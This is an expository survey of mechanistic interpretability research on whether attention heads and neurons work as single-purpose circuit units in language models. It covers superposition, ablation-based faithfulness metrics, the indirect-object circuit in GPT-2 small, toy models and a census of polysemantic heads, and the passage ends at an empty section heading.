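# Attention heads and neurons as units of circuits in language models: the problem of polysemanticity

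## Heads, neurons, circuits and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's learned weights into a procedure that a person can follow. Much of this work looks for circuits, where a circuit is a small part of the model that is responsible for one narrow behaviour. In language models, researchers usually describe a circuit as a set of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, because the architecture is already divided into those parts. But many of these parts are *polysemantic*, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them may be less of a separate module than its diagram suggests. Researchers disagree about whether heads and neurons are the right units. The alternatives are connections between parts, directions inside a head, learned features, and pieces of weight matrices.

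### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it holds a vector, a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, called the residual stream. The vector starts out as an embedding of the token. Each layer i then adds the output of an attention block, a, and the output of an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), m:

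r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every block reads from it through a linear map and writes back by addition, so a block in layer 9 can read what a block in layer 2 added, unless something in between deletes it. The additive form also means that the stream has no *privileged basis*. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any individual coordinate to mean anything.

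Attention blocks move information from one token position to another. Each block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model of about 117 million parameters on which much of this literature rests, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two separable parts. The QK part (query and key) decides where to attend: it compares the vectors at two positions and produces a weight A for how much the later position should take from the earlier one. The OV part (output and value) decides what the head copies over once it attends there. Written out, with xⱼ for the residual vector at position j and W_O and W_V for two learned matrices,

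head output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

If the attention weights are held fixed, a head is linear. It also reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, which affects how many jobs it can do.

Two heads can work together to continue a repeated sequence. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to continue "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D" with "urs". A *previous token head* stores at the position of the first "urs" the information that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", an *induction head* uses this information to find that position and copies "urs" from it.

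The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix to get a longer hidden vector (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the hidden vector would change what the model computes, so the neurons do form a privileged basis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden activations instead, and this difference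 has a large effect on how small a circuit looks.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Because the components of the model pass information to one another by addition, one can draw the whole model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and whole MLP blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output, and each node's input is the sum of the outputs along its incoming edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

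*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the level of detail in the graph as a choice the researcher makes before the search begins. The nodes can be heads and MLP blocks, but a researcher could also give every neuron its own node, split a head into its query, key and value, or use a separate node for each token position. A "unit" is whatever a given analysis treats as its smallest part, and a circuit is a sparse subgraph of these units that is responsible for some behaviour. Rai and colleagues point out that researchers first defined circuits over features, meaning human-interpretable properties that a network encodes, and later extended the term to components.

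The usual way to test whether a unit is responsible for a behavior is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input and checks how the model's behavior changes. The replacement can be zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its value on a different input. Zero is the simplest choice but probably the worst, since later parts of the model may rely on the unit's average output as if it were a constant. The mean avoids that problem. A value from another input also has the advantage of being one the unit actually produces.

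The same operation works on edges. Let z be the output of an earlier node u on the current run, z′ its output on a corrupted input, and e equal to 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Hanna and colleagues then feed node v the following sum:

input to v = Σ over u of [ e · z + (1 − e) · z′ ]

So v can receive the true output of u while some other node receives the corrupted one.

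To score a circuit C within a model M, one picks a metric m for the task, most often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and ablates everything outside C. Writing m(∅) for the metric when everything is ablated,

faithfulness(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 4 in the full model, by 0 in the fully ablated model, and by 3 in the circuit on its own. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.75. The ideal is 1, but the score can exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit reduce this difference in the full model.

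A faithful circuit may still leave out something important. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms for one task, either of which is enough. Each of them alone is perfectly faithful, and each of them alone is half of the story. Completeness is meant to catch this. Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues after them, ablate the circuit and keep the rest:

completeness(C) = [ m(M∖C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

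The best score is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives an older, stricter definition. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with about the same performance. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice one can only test a sample of them.

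Faithfulness scores are hard to compare between papers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, call circuit metrics "largely not standardized". They add that people use faithfulness for two goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation procedure often change the score significantly. A score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the ablated activations.

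Ablating one unit at a time costs a run of the model for each. That is tedious for 32,491 edges and worse for neurons: Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, work with models that have between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. One runs the model on the clean input and on the corrupted input, then runs a single backward pass, which yields the slope of the metric with respect to every activation. Multiplying the slope by the change that a swap would make gives

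estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

for each activation a and its corrupted counterpart a′. This is a straight-line guess, and it fails where the slope happens to be flat at the starting point. A common repair, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching, a more recent variant, changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear steps. Either way, the researcher ranks the units and keeps the top of the list.

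### The circuit for indirect objects

The standard example of a circuit made of heads comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference is 3.56. Mueller and colleagues still count IOI among the most studied tasks in the field.

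Wang and colleagues sort the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. At the last token, *name mover heads* attend to an earlier name and copy it to the output. On their own they might copy either name, but *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, here John) change the name movers' queries so that they attend to Mary instead. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that act at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads*, which use the output of *previous token heads*, provide much the same signal by another route. *Negative name mover heads* lower the score of the right answer, perhaps limiting the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed.

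Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the heads outside it with their mean outputs over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. Unlike the formula above, this ratio does not subtract the fully ablated baseline. The circuit is described in terms of heads partly because Wang and colleagues were looking for heads. They left the MLP blocks running throughout, and knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the heads do not do it alone.

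The circuit did less well on completeness. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, which led them to discover the backup name movers. Tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no further problems. But a greedy search for damaging subsets found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, most of the original logit difference. People usually couldn't make sense of these sets. The circuit is good by the standards of the field, but it clearly misses something in the model.

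### Polysemantic units and what researchers put in their place

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) begin by observing that some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to one recognisable property of the input, while others, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated properties. They call these properties features, though they admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of the term. They suppose that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. If these directions lined up with the neurons, the network would be fairly easy to interpret.

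Superposition is a proposed explanation for why neurons often do not correspond to single features. In this account, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A space of n dimensions can fit only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any moment, there is little interference and a nonlinearity can filter out most of it. One toy model was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were inactive 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

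If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons could also occur in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own, because the layer might still store its features along directions that do not align with individual neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mixture of features.

Suppose the features really are overlapping directions. Then one can try to learn the directions and use those as the units. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

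x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here the vᵢ are the dictionary's directions, the fᵢ measure how strongly each one is present (most are zero on any given input), b is a constant, and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reproduce. The learned entries are also called latents. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the activation had dimensions, and the error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They keep ε in the graph as a separate node, which makes the error visible, but part of the circuit remains unexplained.

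A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input rather than reconstructing the activation it is given. It also uses only a few active latents, so it provides a sparse approximation of the block's computation. With either tool, the nodes of a circuit can be learned features instead of neurons. Researchers hope that each feature represents one thing, but the training objective doesn't measure whether it does.

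### Three claims behind a diagram of heads

Someone who draws a circuit of heads and calls it the mechanism for a task is usually assuming that the model is modular at the level of components. That assumption bundles together three claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

- *One role per unit.* A given head or MLP block does a single job.
- *Few units per role.* A given job sits in a handful of units and is not smeared across dozens.
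- *Separate units for unrelated tasks.* The circuits for two tasks that have nothing to do with each other share few or no units.

The IOI circuit bears on two of these claims. The backup name movers fit poorly with "few units per role", since heads throughout the later layers can take over the job of copying a name. The induction heads are a problem for "one role per unit". Researchers knew them as heads that continue repeated text, but Wang and colleagues found that their output in this circuit serves as a pointer to where a name had occurred. A study of one task provides no evidence about the remaining claim.

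The claim that each unit has one role depends on what counts as one role. A head that copies names in one sentence and numbers in another could be said to have two roles, or the single role of copying. A broad enough description makes almost any unit look monosemantic, so evidence for or against the claim is only as good as the descriptions it uses.

An invented model makes it easier to see that one of the claims can be true while another is false. The model has twelve heads and two unrelated tasks, closing brackets and naming a country's capital. Closing brackets requires tracking how deep the nesting goes and recalling which type of bracket opened last. Naming the capital requires carrying the country's name to the end of the sentence and retrieving the city. If each of these four jobs has its own head and the other eight heads are idle, all three claims hold.

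If head 1 instead did both bracket jobs, it would have two roles, so "one role per unit" would be false. Each job would still be done by a single head, and the bracket circuit would still share nothing with the capital circuit. A researcher who only compared circuits across tasks would therefore see perfect separation and miss that head 1 has two roles.

Alternatively, suppose that in the original example nine heads share the job of carrying the country's name, each supplying a ninth of the signal and doing nothing else. Every head has one role and the two tasks stay separate, but "few units per role" fails. Ablating any one of the nine would barely change the answer, so a search that keeps only units with a large individual effect could miss them all.

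The easiest case to misread adds to the tidy model a head that records which token came just before the current one. Suppose both unrelated tasks need this head. It has only one role, and no other head shares that role, but it appears in both circuits. The tasks no longer use separate units, even though no head in the model is polysemantic. Overlap between two circuits may therefore mean either that a head does two jobs or that both tasks need the same job done, and a list of heads is not enough to determine which.

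## How one head or neuron can carry several functions: theory and small models

Whether a unit can do two jobs by itself depends partly on how much it can write to the residual stream. A neuron can write only multiples of one fixed vector, w, because its activation is a single number, h, which the down-projection multiplies by w. Suppose a neuron fires for both poetry and dice. If h is 2 in both cases, later layers receive 2w from it either way. Distinguishing the two cases then requires another signal, such as the output of a second neuron that fires for poetry but not for dice.

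An attention head can write in many more independent directions than a neuron can. When it attends to position j, it adds a multiple of W_O W_V xⱼ to the stream, and the direction of this vector depends on xⱼ. The number of independent directions a matrix can write in is its *rank*, which can be as high as 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. A head could therefore write the result of one job along a direction u and the result of an unrelated job along a perpendicular direction v. A later component that reads along u would pick up only the first result.

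In *HeadVis*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic about a tool for visualising heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, because later components can separate its outputs without help from other heads. Separating the outputs of a polysemantic neuron always requires other neurons, which they count as superposition by definition. They also found a head with three unrelated jobs in one of Anthropic's language models, but have not determined whether this involves superposition.

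The rank argument concerns only what a head can write. At each token, a head has one set of attention weights that sum to 1, so two functions needed at the same token must share that attention. Functions needed at different tokens don't interfere with each other in this way.

Polysemantic neurons are also not always cases of superposition, at least on the stricter definition, which requires more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and one neuron responds to the sum of the features while the other responds to their difference. Both neurons are polysemantic, and neither can be understood without the other. But the layer has enough dimensions to represent both features at right angles, so there is no superposition in this stricter sense. The practical part of the argument still holds. Nobody can work out what information a polysemantic neuron passes to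 later layers by looking at that neuron alone, whereas this is sometimes possible for a polysemantic head.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Lawrence Chan (2024) uses the stricter definition in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. He describes three ways polysemanticity could arise without superposition. He writes mostly about neurons but thinks most of his points also apply to heads.

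One possibility is the case already mentioned, in which a layer has enough neurons but its features do not line up with them. Sometimes the computation itself calls for this. Suppose a small network has to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. A layer of neurons cannot multiply directly, but it can approximate squares with straight-line pieces, and

xy = ¼ [ (x + y)² − (x − y)² ]

So a good solution has some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Chan trained a network of four neurons on this task and found roughly this solution. A neuron that computes max(0, x + y) outputs 2 when x is 2 and y is 0, and also when x is 0 and y is 2. To a researcher who varies one input at a time, it appears to detect two unrelated things. But the problem has only two dimensions and the network has four neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be the cause. Chan admits that one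 could call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neuron was monosemantic and the researcher was looking for the wrong features.

Training can also produce the same misalignment when the task doesn't require it. Chan trained one-layer networks on small problems, such as taking the absolute value of each of several sparse inputs, where a perfect solution with one feature per neuron exists. The networks often got stuck in slightly worse solutions that mixed features. When he made them wide enough to reach zero error every time, they still tended to reach polysemantic solutions. He cites a 2024 workshop paper on "incidental polysemanticity" that found something similar: random starting weights happen to assign two features to one neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. When features are sparse, this overlap adds little error, because the two features rarely appear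 together.

Correlation also causes polysemanticity, because when two properties of the text nearly always occur together, a model loses little by using one neuron to track a blend of both. Chan doubts that this explains the obvious cases in language models, where the topics a neuron responds to are almost certainly unrelated.

Another possibility is that a network represents features nonlinearly, rather than as directions. Chan cites work by the research company Conjecture in which merely scaling up the activations of one layer changed an image classifier's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". If a vector's length matters as well as its direction, one direction can carry more than one meaning. Chan expects real networks to have some nonlinear features, but he thinks most of what they represent is linear, because linear probes and steering methods work so well.

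The remaining possibility on Chan's list is a network that has no meaningful features and works more like a lookup table. Mathematicians have built networks that memorise arbitrary labels by extracting individual bits from their inputs or weights. These constructions need extremely large or small weights, and Chan doubts that training would produce them. Something similar might still occur where a model has to memorise a lot of patternless data.

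Chan has not demonstrated any of this in a real model, and he believes that superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity. The distinction still matters for the choice of units. If a layer has no more features than neurons and the features are orthogonal, rotating the activation space recovers them without adding units. If the layer has more features than neurons, no rotation can recover them all, and a researcher needs something like the large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

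### Six features on four neurons

To see how superposition affects a circuit, suppose four neurons have to carry six features, A to F. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each feature gets its own pair. When a feature is active, it adds 1 to the activation of each neuron in its pair. A later layer reads a feature by adding up the activations of its pair, and counts the feature as present if the sum exceeds 1.5.

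| Feature | Its neurons | Sum when only A is active | Sum when A and F are active | Sum when only this feature is active and neuron 1 is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1, 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 3, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When only A is present, only A's sum passes the threshold, so the reading is correct. The same holds for any other feature on its own. When A and F are both present, all four neurons are on, so all six features are read as present even though four of them are absent.

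This arrangement is better than a dedicated neuron for each feature only if the features are rare. A layer with dedicated neurons would always represent A to D correctly and miss E and F entirely. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, the dedicated layer makes a mistake on about 2% of inputs and the shared layer on about 0.15%. At 20%, the error rates are nearly equal, at 36% for the dedicated layer and 34% for the shared one. At 30%, the shared layer is worse, with 58% against 51%. A different readout would move the crossing point, but Elhage and colleagues found the same effect of rarity in their trained toy networks.

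With neuron 1 deleted, A, B and C fall short of the threshold when active alone, while D, E and F alone still read correctly. A researcher who studies only A would see that only neurons 1 and 2 matter and would correctly draw a two-neuron circuit. The circuit would score perfectly on faithfulness, because A still reads correctly with neurons 3 and 4 deleted, and on completeness, because A never reads as present with neurons 1 and 2 deleted. To discover that neuron 1 also serves B and C, the researcher has to delete it and test something other than A.

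*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise warns that if heads are in superposition, ablating one disrupts several unrelated functions, so the ablation shows that the head matters but not what it does. By the rank argument, this can happen even when no other heads are involved, because deleting a head that has three functions removes all three. If the head writes its three results along separate directions, one can delete a single direction and leave the other two functions intact. This is not possible for Neuron 1, which writes along only one direction.

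The example also complicates comparisons between circuits. A and B share one neuron even though they are unrelated and have no job in common. The unrelated tasks in the previous section shared a head because both needed to record the preceding token. Lists of each circuit's units would look much the same in both cases.

Circuits that share no neurons can also interfere. A and F have no neurons in common, yet they interfere more than any other pair. When both are active, the layer's readouts show four features that are not present, compared with two when A and B are active together. The interference arises because the readouts add up neurons from both circuits, so comparing the two lists of neurons would not reveal it.

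### Toy models of attention superposition

The six-feature example was designed by hand. Researchers at Anthropic asked whether training would arrange the work of attention heads in a similar way. They reported their first attempt to find out in the May 2023 *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes that they asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain patterns, called skip-trigrams, occurred more often than by chance. In a skip-trigram, if token A has appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, then the next token is C. They chose skip-trigrams that a single head cannot handle together. Suppose that 0 followed later by 1 predicts 4, while 0 followed later by 2 predicts 5. A head can attend from either the 1 or the 2 back to the 0, but what it copies depends only on the token it attends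 to, which is 0 both times. It therefore writes the same output in both cases, raising the scores of 4 and 5 alike. Anthropic calls such patterns *OV-incoherent*.

When the data contained more of these incompatible patterns than a model had heads, the trained model spread each pattern over at least two heads. The Anthropic team called this attention head superposition and advised caution about studying any head in isolation.

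Two months later, Anthropic's July 2023 update partly withdrew this interpretation. The team had worked out how a simpler, two-head model works and found that two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without error. The first head attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of the completion that would be right if a 0 had appeared earlier (4 after a 1, 5 after a 2). If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing, so the first head's prediction is unchanged. If there is no 0, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel and the model predicts every token equally.

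The two heads together compute an "if". Whether the model has more functions than heads depends on how one counts functions. It has many if each skip-trigram counts as one, which sounds like superposition, but only two, a guess and a cancellation, if each step of the algorithm counts as one. Anthropic's researchers had counted functions before they understood the algorithm, and they wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

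Even so, the trained heads split the skip-trigrams between them, instead of one head doing all the guessing and the other all the cancelling. Presumably each head guesses for some patterns and cancels for others, which would make the heads polysemantic even on the better description. This resembles Chan's case, in which features fit into the available space but don't line up with the units.

*Gated Attention Blocks* used the same kind of data to test a way of undoing the mixture. It trains a replacement attention block to produce the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, with a penalty that encourages each replacement head to stay inactive most of the time. On several of these datasets, each pattern ended up in a single replacement head. This shows that heads that each handle one pattern can reproduce the original block's behaviour, but the original heads may not be a compressed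 version of them, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

A toy model was built in reply to Anthropic's to look for a different reason for heads to share work. Each input contained two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and ended in a 0. At the 0, the model had to produce a token that depended on the pair, regardless of order. The earlier obstacle is gone because the current token is always 0, but the task is difficult because the answer depends on two earlier tokens at once.

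The trained model had two heads, and each learned a strict order of preference. One attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other had the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2). Suppose the input contains a 3 and a 4. The first head attends to the 3, which rules out a 2, so it raises the scores for the pairs 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the scores for 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets a contribution from both heads, so it gets the highest score. Someone who looked at either head alone would see it promoting several answers, most of them wrong.

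This computation is certainly distributed, but a single head with at least four dimensions can solve the same task by attending equally to both signal tokens and writing a blend that identifies the pair. So the two-head model could have solved the task without sharing it between heads, at least when they had that many dimensions, but it still learned the reversed preferences. Two heads with only one dimension each also reached perfect accuracy, and in that case the sharing may have been more necessary. One of the people who built the model later agreed that a distributed representation with interference is not enough for true superposition.

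Anthropic's team avoided the counting problem in another toy model, described on its Transformer Circuits Thread, by fixing the number of functions in advance. They generated random weights for five attention heads, each with sparse attention and sparse outputs, and computed their combined output. Then they trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce it. The five original heads count as the true "attentional features", which the smaller model has to represent with fewer heads. The arrangements it learned strongly resembled the geometry that Elhage and colleagues had found for ordinary features.

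This is better evidence that training can produce attention superposition, since nobody can object that five was the wrong count. But it depends on the assumption that the functions of a real attention layer come in pieces shaped like heads and are rarely active together. This assumption is built into the data, so the experiment cannot test it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues recall in *Progress on Attention* that a toy model was part of the reason Anthropic made attention superposition a research priority. In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that past toy models, including Anthropic's own, do produce forms of attention superposition, but that it is unclear whether real heads do the same.

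### Independent processes that share heads

A separate line of work starts from the data rather than the heads. Researchers who build the process that generates the training text can use probability theory to work out what an ideal predictor must track, then check where a trained transformer stores that information.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used five small processes running side by side. Each process has a hidden state that changes at every step, and each emits a symbol. The model receives each combination of five symbols as a single token, one of 432 possible, and nothing in the token indicates that five processes produced it. Data of this kind are called *factored*, and each process is a factor.

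To predict the next token, a model has to track what the earlier tokens imply about the hidden states. It could do this for all five processes jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or for each process separately, which takes two dimensions each, or 10 in total. If the processes are independent, the separate version loses no information. A small transformer with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream learned the separate version. About 10 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variance in its activations, while the joint version would have needed 135. The model represented each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Larger models with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint version, gave similar results.

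The model's representations therefore divide cleanly along the factors of the data, but its attention heads need not. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) reports that in transformers trained on factored processes, some heads specialise in one factor. In other cases, several heads combine to serve one factor, or one head contributes to several factors at once.

The reason is that the outputs of the heads add up. Let P_k be the projection onto the subspace of factor k, and number the heads by h. The update that factor k receives from attention at position i is

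update to k at i = P_k · Σ_h Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · W_Oʰ W_Vʰ xⱼ

Correct prediction fixes the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore only the total over the heads on the right-hand side. Many different sets of heads have the same total.

Suppose factor 1 needs to take 0.8 of its information from the last token and 0.2 from the token before it, and factor 2 needs 0.4 and 0.6. With one head for each factor, the attention patterns would be (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and a researcher could read the computation from them. But one head could always attend to the last token and the other always to the token before it. The first head would write with strength 0.8 into the subspace of factor 1 and 0.4 into that of factor 2, and the second would write with strengths 0.2 and 0.6. Both factors would receive the same information as before, but the attention patterns would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither pattern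 matches the proportions either factor requires, and deleting either head would damage both factors.

*Effective subspace attention* is the study's measure for recovering the computation in such cases. It is a single number that combines how strongly the heads attend from one position to another with how strongly they write into a given subspace. A simple version for factor k would be

Eₖ(i, j) = Σ_h gₖʰ · Aʰᵢⱼ

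where gₖʰ is the strength with which head h writes into the subspace of factor k. In the example with two shared heads, this gives 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8 for factor 1 and the last token, and 0.2 for the token before it. The required pattern reappears, although no head has it. The study reports that individual heads can look uninterpretable while the combined contribution implements exactly the computation that the theory predicts.

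The measure can only be used if the subspaces are known beforehand. In a factored process, the design of the data determines them. In a language model trained on ordinary text, researchers would first have to find them, and if they chose the wrong ones, the measure would add up contributions to something the model does not use.

According to the study, whether the heads specialise depends on the spectrum of the process that generates the data, the number of heads, and the course of training. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures* (2025) supplies the underlying theory, and Simplex (2025), a research organisation that studies transformers, gives a plainer account of it.

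The natural way to track a hidden state is to revise a belief about it after each token. Attention can't do this within one layer, because it has to look at all the earlier tokens at once and add up a contribution from each. How much an earlier token should count depends on how quickly past states stop influencing the current one. For example, a process with three hidden states might stay in its current state 60% of the time and move to each of the other states 20% of the time. A token's effect on the belief is then multiplied by 0.4 at each step, so a token d steps back should count in proportion to 0.4ᵈ. The number 0.4 is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, and the spectrum is the set of these eigenvalues. For a single process of this type, the theory predicted the attention patterns of small trained transformers and the vectors their heads write.

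Extending the argument to two independent processes suggests when they should share a head. If both have the eigenvalue 0.4, they need the same attention pattern, so one head can handle both by writing each update into a separate subspace. This head would be polysemantic without superposition, as the rank argument allows, although one could also say that it has a single function, averaging the past with a certain rate of forgetting, and applies it to both processes. If the eigenvalues are 0.4 and 0.2, the patterns differ and two specialised heads are the natural solution.

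A process has a negative eigenvalue when it tends to leave its current state. If the eigenvalue is −0.4, a token should count positively at even distances and negatively at odd ones. Attention weights cannot be negative, so this process needs two heads, one for even distances and one for odd, with the second writing its result with the opposite sign. The process whose eigenvalue is 0.4 can use the same two heads by adding their results. The two independent processes then share both heads, with one head handling even distances for both processes and the other handling odd distances, so neither head fits the assumption of one head per process. These cases are deductions that ignore the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, but they show how sharing can follow from the data even when there are as many heads as processes.

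Several arrangements of heads can predict equally well, so the one a model ends up with depends on the course of training. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a simplified task in which the relevant signal sits at a single position. In their model the heads start unspecialised, then line up with different parts of the signal one after another. They note that in practice many heads learn much the same thing. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trains small BERT models, which fill in masked words, on datasets of different sizes, and measures how closely their best heads for each grammatical relation follow the syntax of the sentence. A head may therefore lack a distinct role because training stopped early or data ran short, even if specialised heads would have worked well in that model.

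In all of these experiments, the experimenters knew the functions before looking at the heads, so they could say with confidence that two independent computations shared a head. But they also chose how many functions there were, how often they were active and how many heads had to carry them. Those choices largely determine how much sharing appears, so the frequency of sharing in a toy model cannot be used to estimate its frequency in GPT-2. Evidence about real models has to come from the models themselves. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that the pieces into which its method divides attention weights usually span several heads.

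## What heads and neurons do across ordinary text

Researchers who study a head on a task such as indirect object identification see what it does on only one kind of sentence. If the head also completes web addresses, they won't find that out from those sentences. To see more of what a unit does, researchers run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and look at where the unit is active. They have done this for every head in GPT-2 small, a few heads in larger models, and a great many neurons.

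### A census of the heads in GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on every attention layer of GPT-2 small and used its features to judge the heads. Each head produces 64 numbers before the output matrix maps them into the residual stream, so the twelve heads of a layer together produce a vector of 768. The SAE learns directions in this joint space. Each direction d divides into twelve slices, one per head, and a longer slice means that the head contributes more to the feature:

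share of feature i due to head k = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

A head scores 1 for a feature it writes alone and about 0.08 for a feature that twelve heads write equally. For each of the 144 heads, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest scores, read examples of text on which they fire, and decided whether the ten belonged together.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
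| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More mixed than that | 118 | 81.9% |

The paper estimates that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. This counts all the heads below the first row, 130 out of 144, including the eight with only one or two odd features. Without those eight, the figure is 85%.

Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to refute the idea that a head has a single role, whereas ten related features are only weak evidence for it, because an eleventh might be different. This assumes that the unrelated features are real, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may have learned some misleading ones. They could interpret only about 80% of the features they sampled at random.

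If every head had a single role and each of its ten features had a one-in-five chance of being meaningless, about 11% of heads would show ten related features, close to the 9.7% in the census. But another 57% would show one or two exceptions, whereas only 5.5% did in the census. Meaningless features alone therefore can't explain the result, though they may have put some heads in the wrong row.

The scores also don't reflect how often a feature is active, because they depend only on the SAE's weights. A feature that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires in every paragraph, and a head that almost always does one job but occasionally does another would still count as polysemantic. Because the ranking favours features that come mostly from one head, it tends to miss work that several heads share.

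To check the method without SAEs, Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero). Its top features suggested two tasks, so they wrote a set of artificial prompts for each. In one set, the model had to repeat a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". In the other, it had to continue the string of characters at the end of a web address. In both sets, ablating 10.2 hurt the model's predictions more than ablating any other head in layer 10. This is good evidence that the head contributes to both tasks, but they checked only one head out of 130 this way.

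### Heads with separable behaviours

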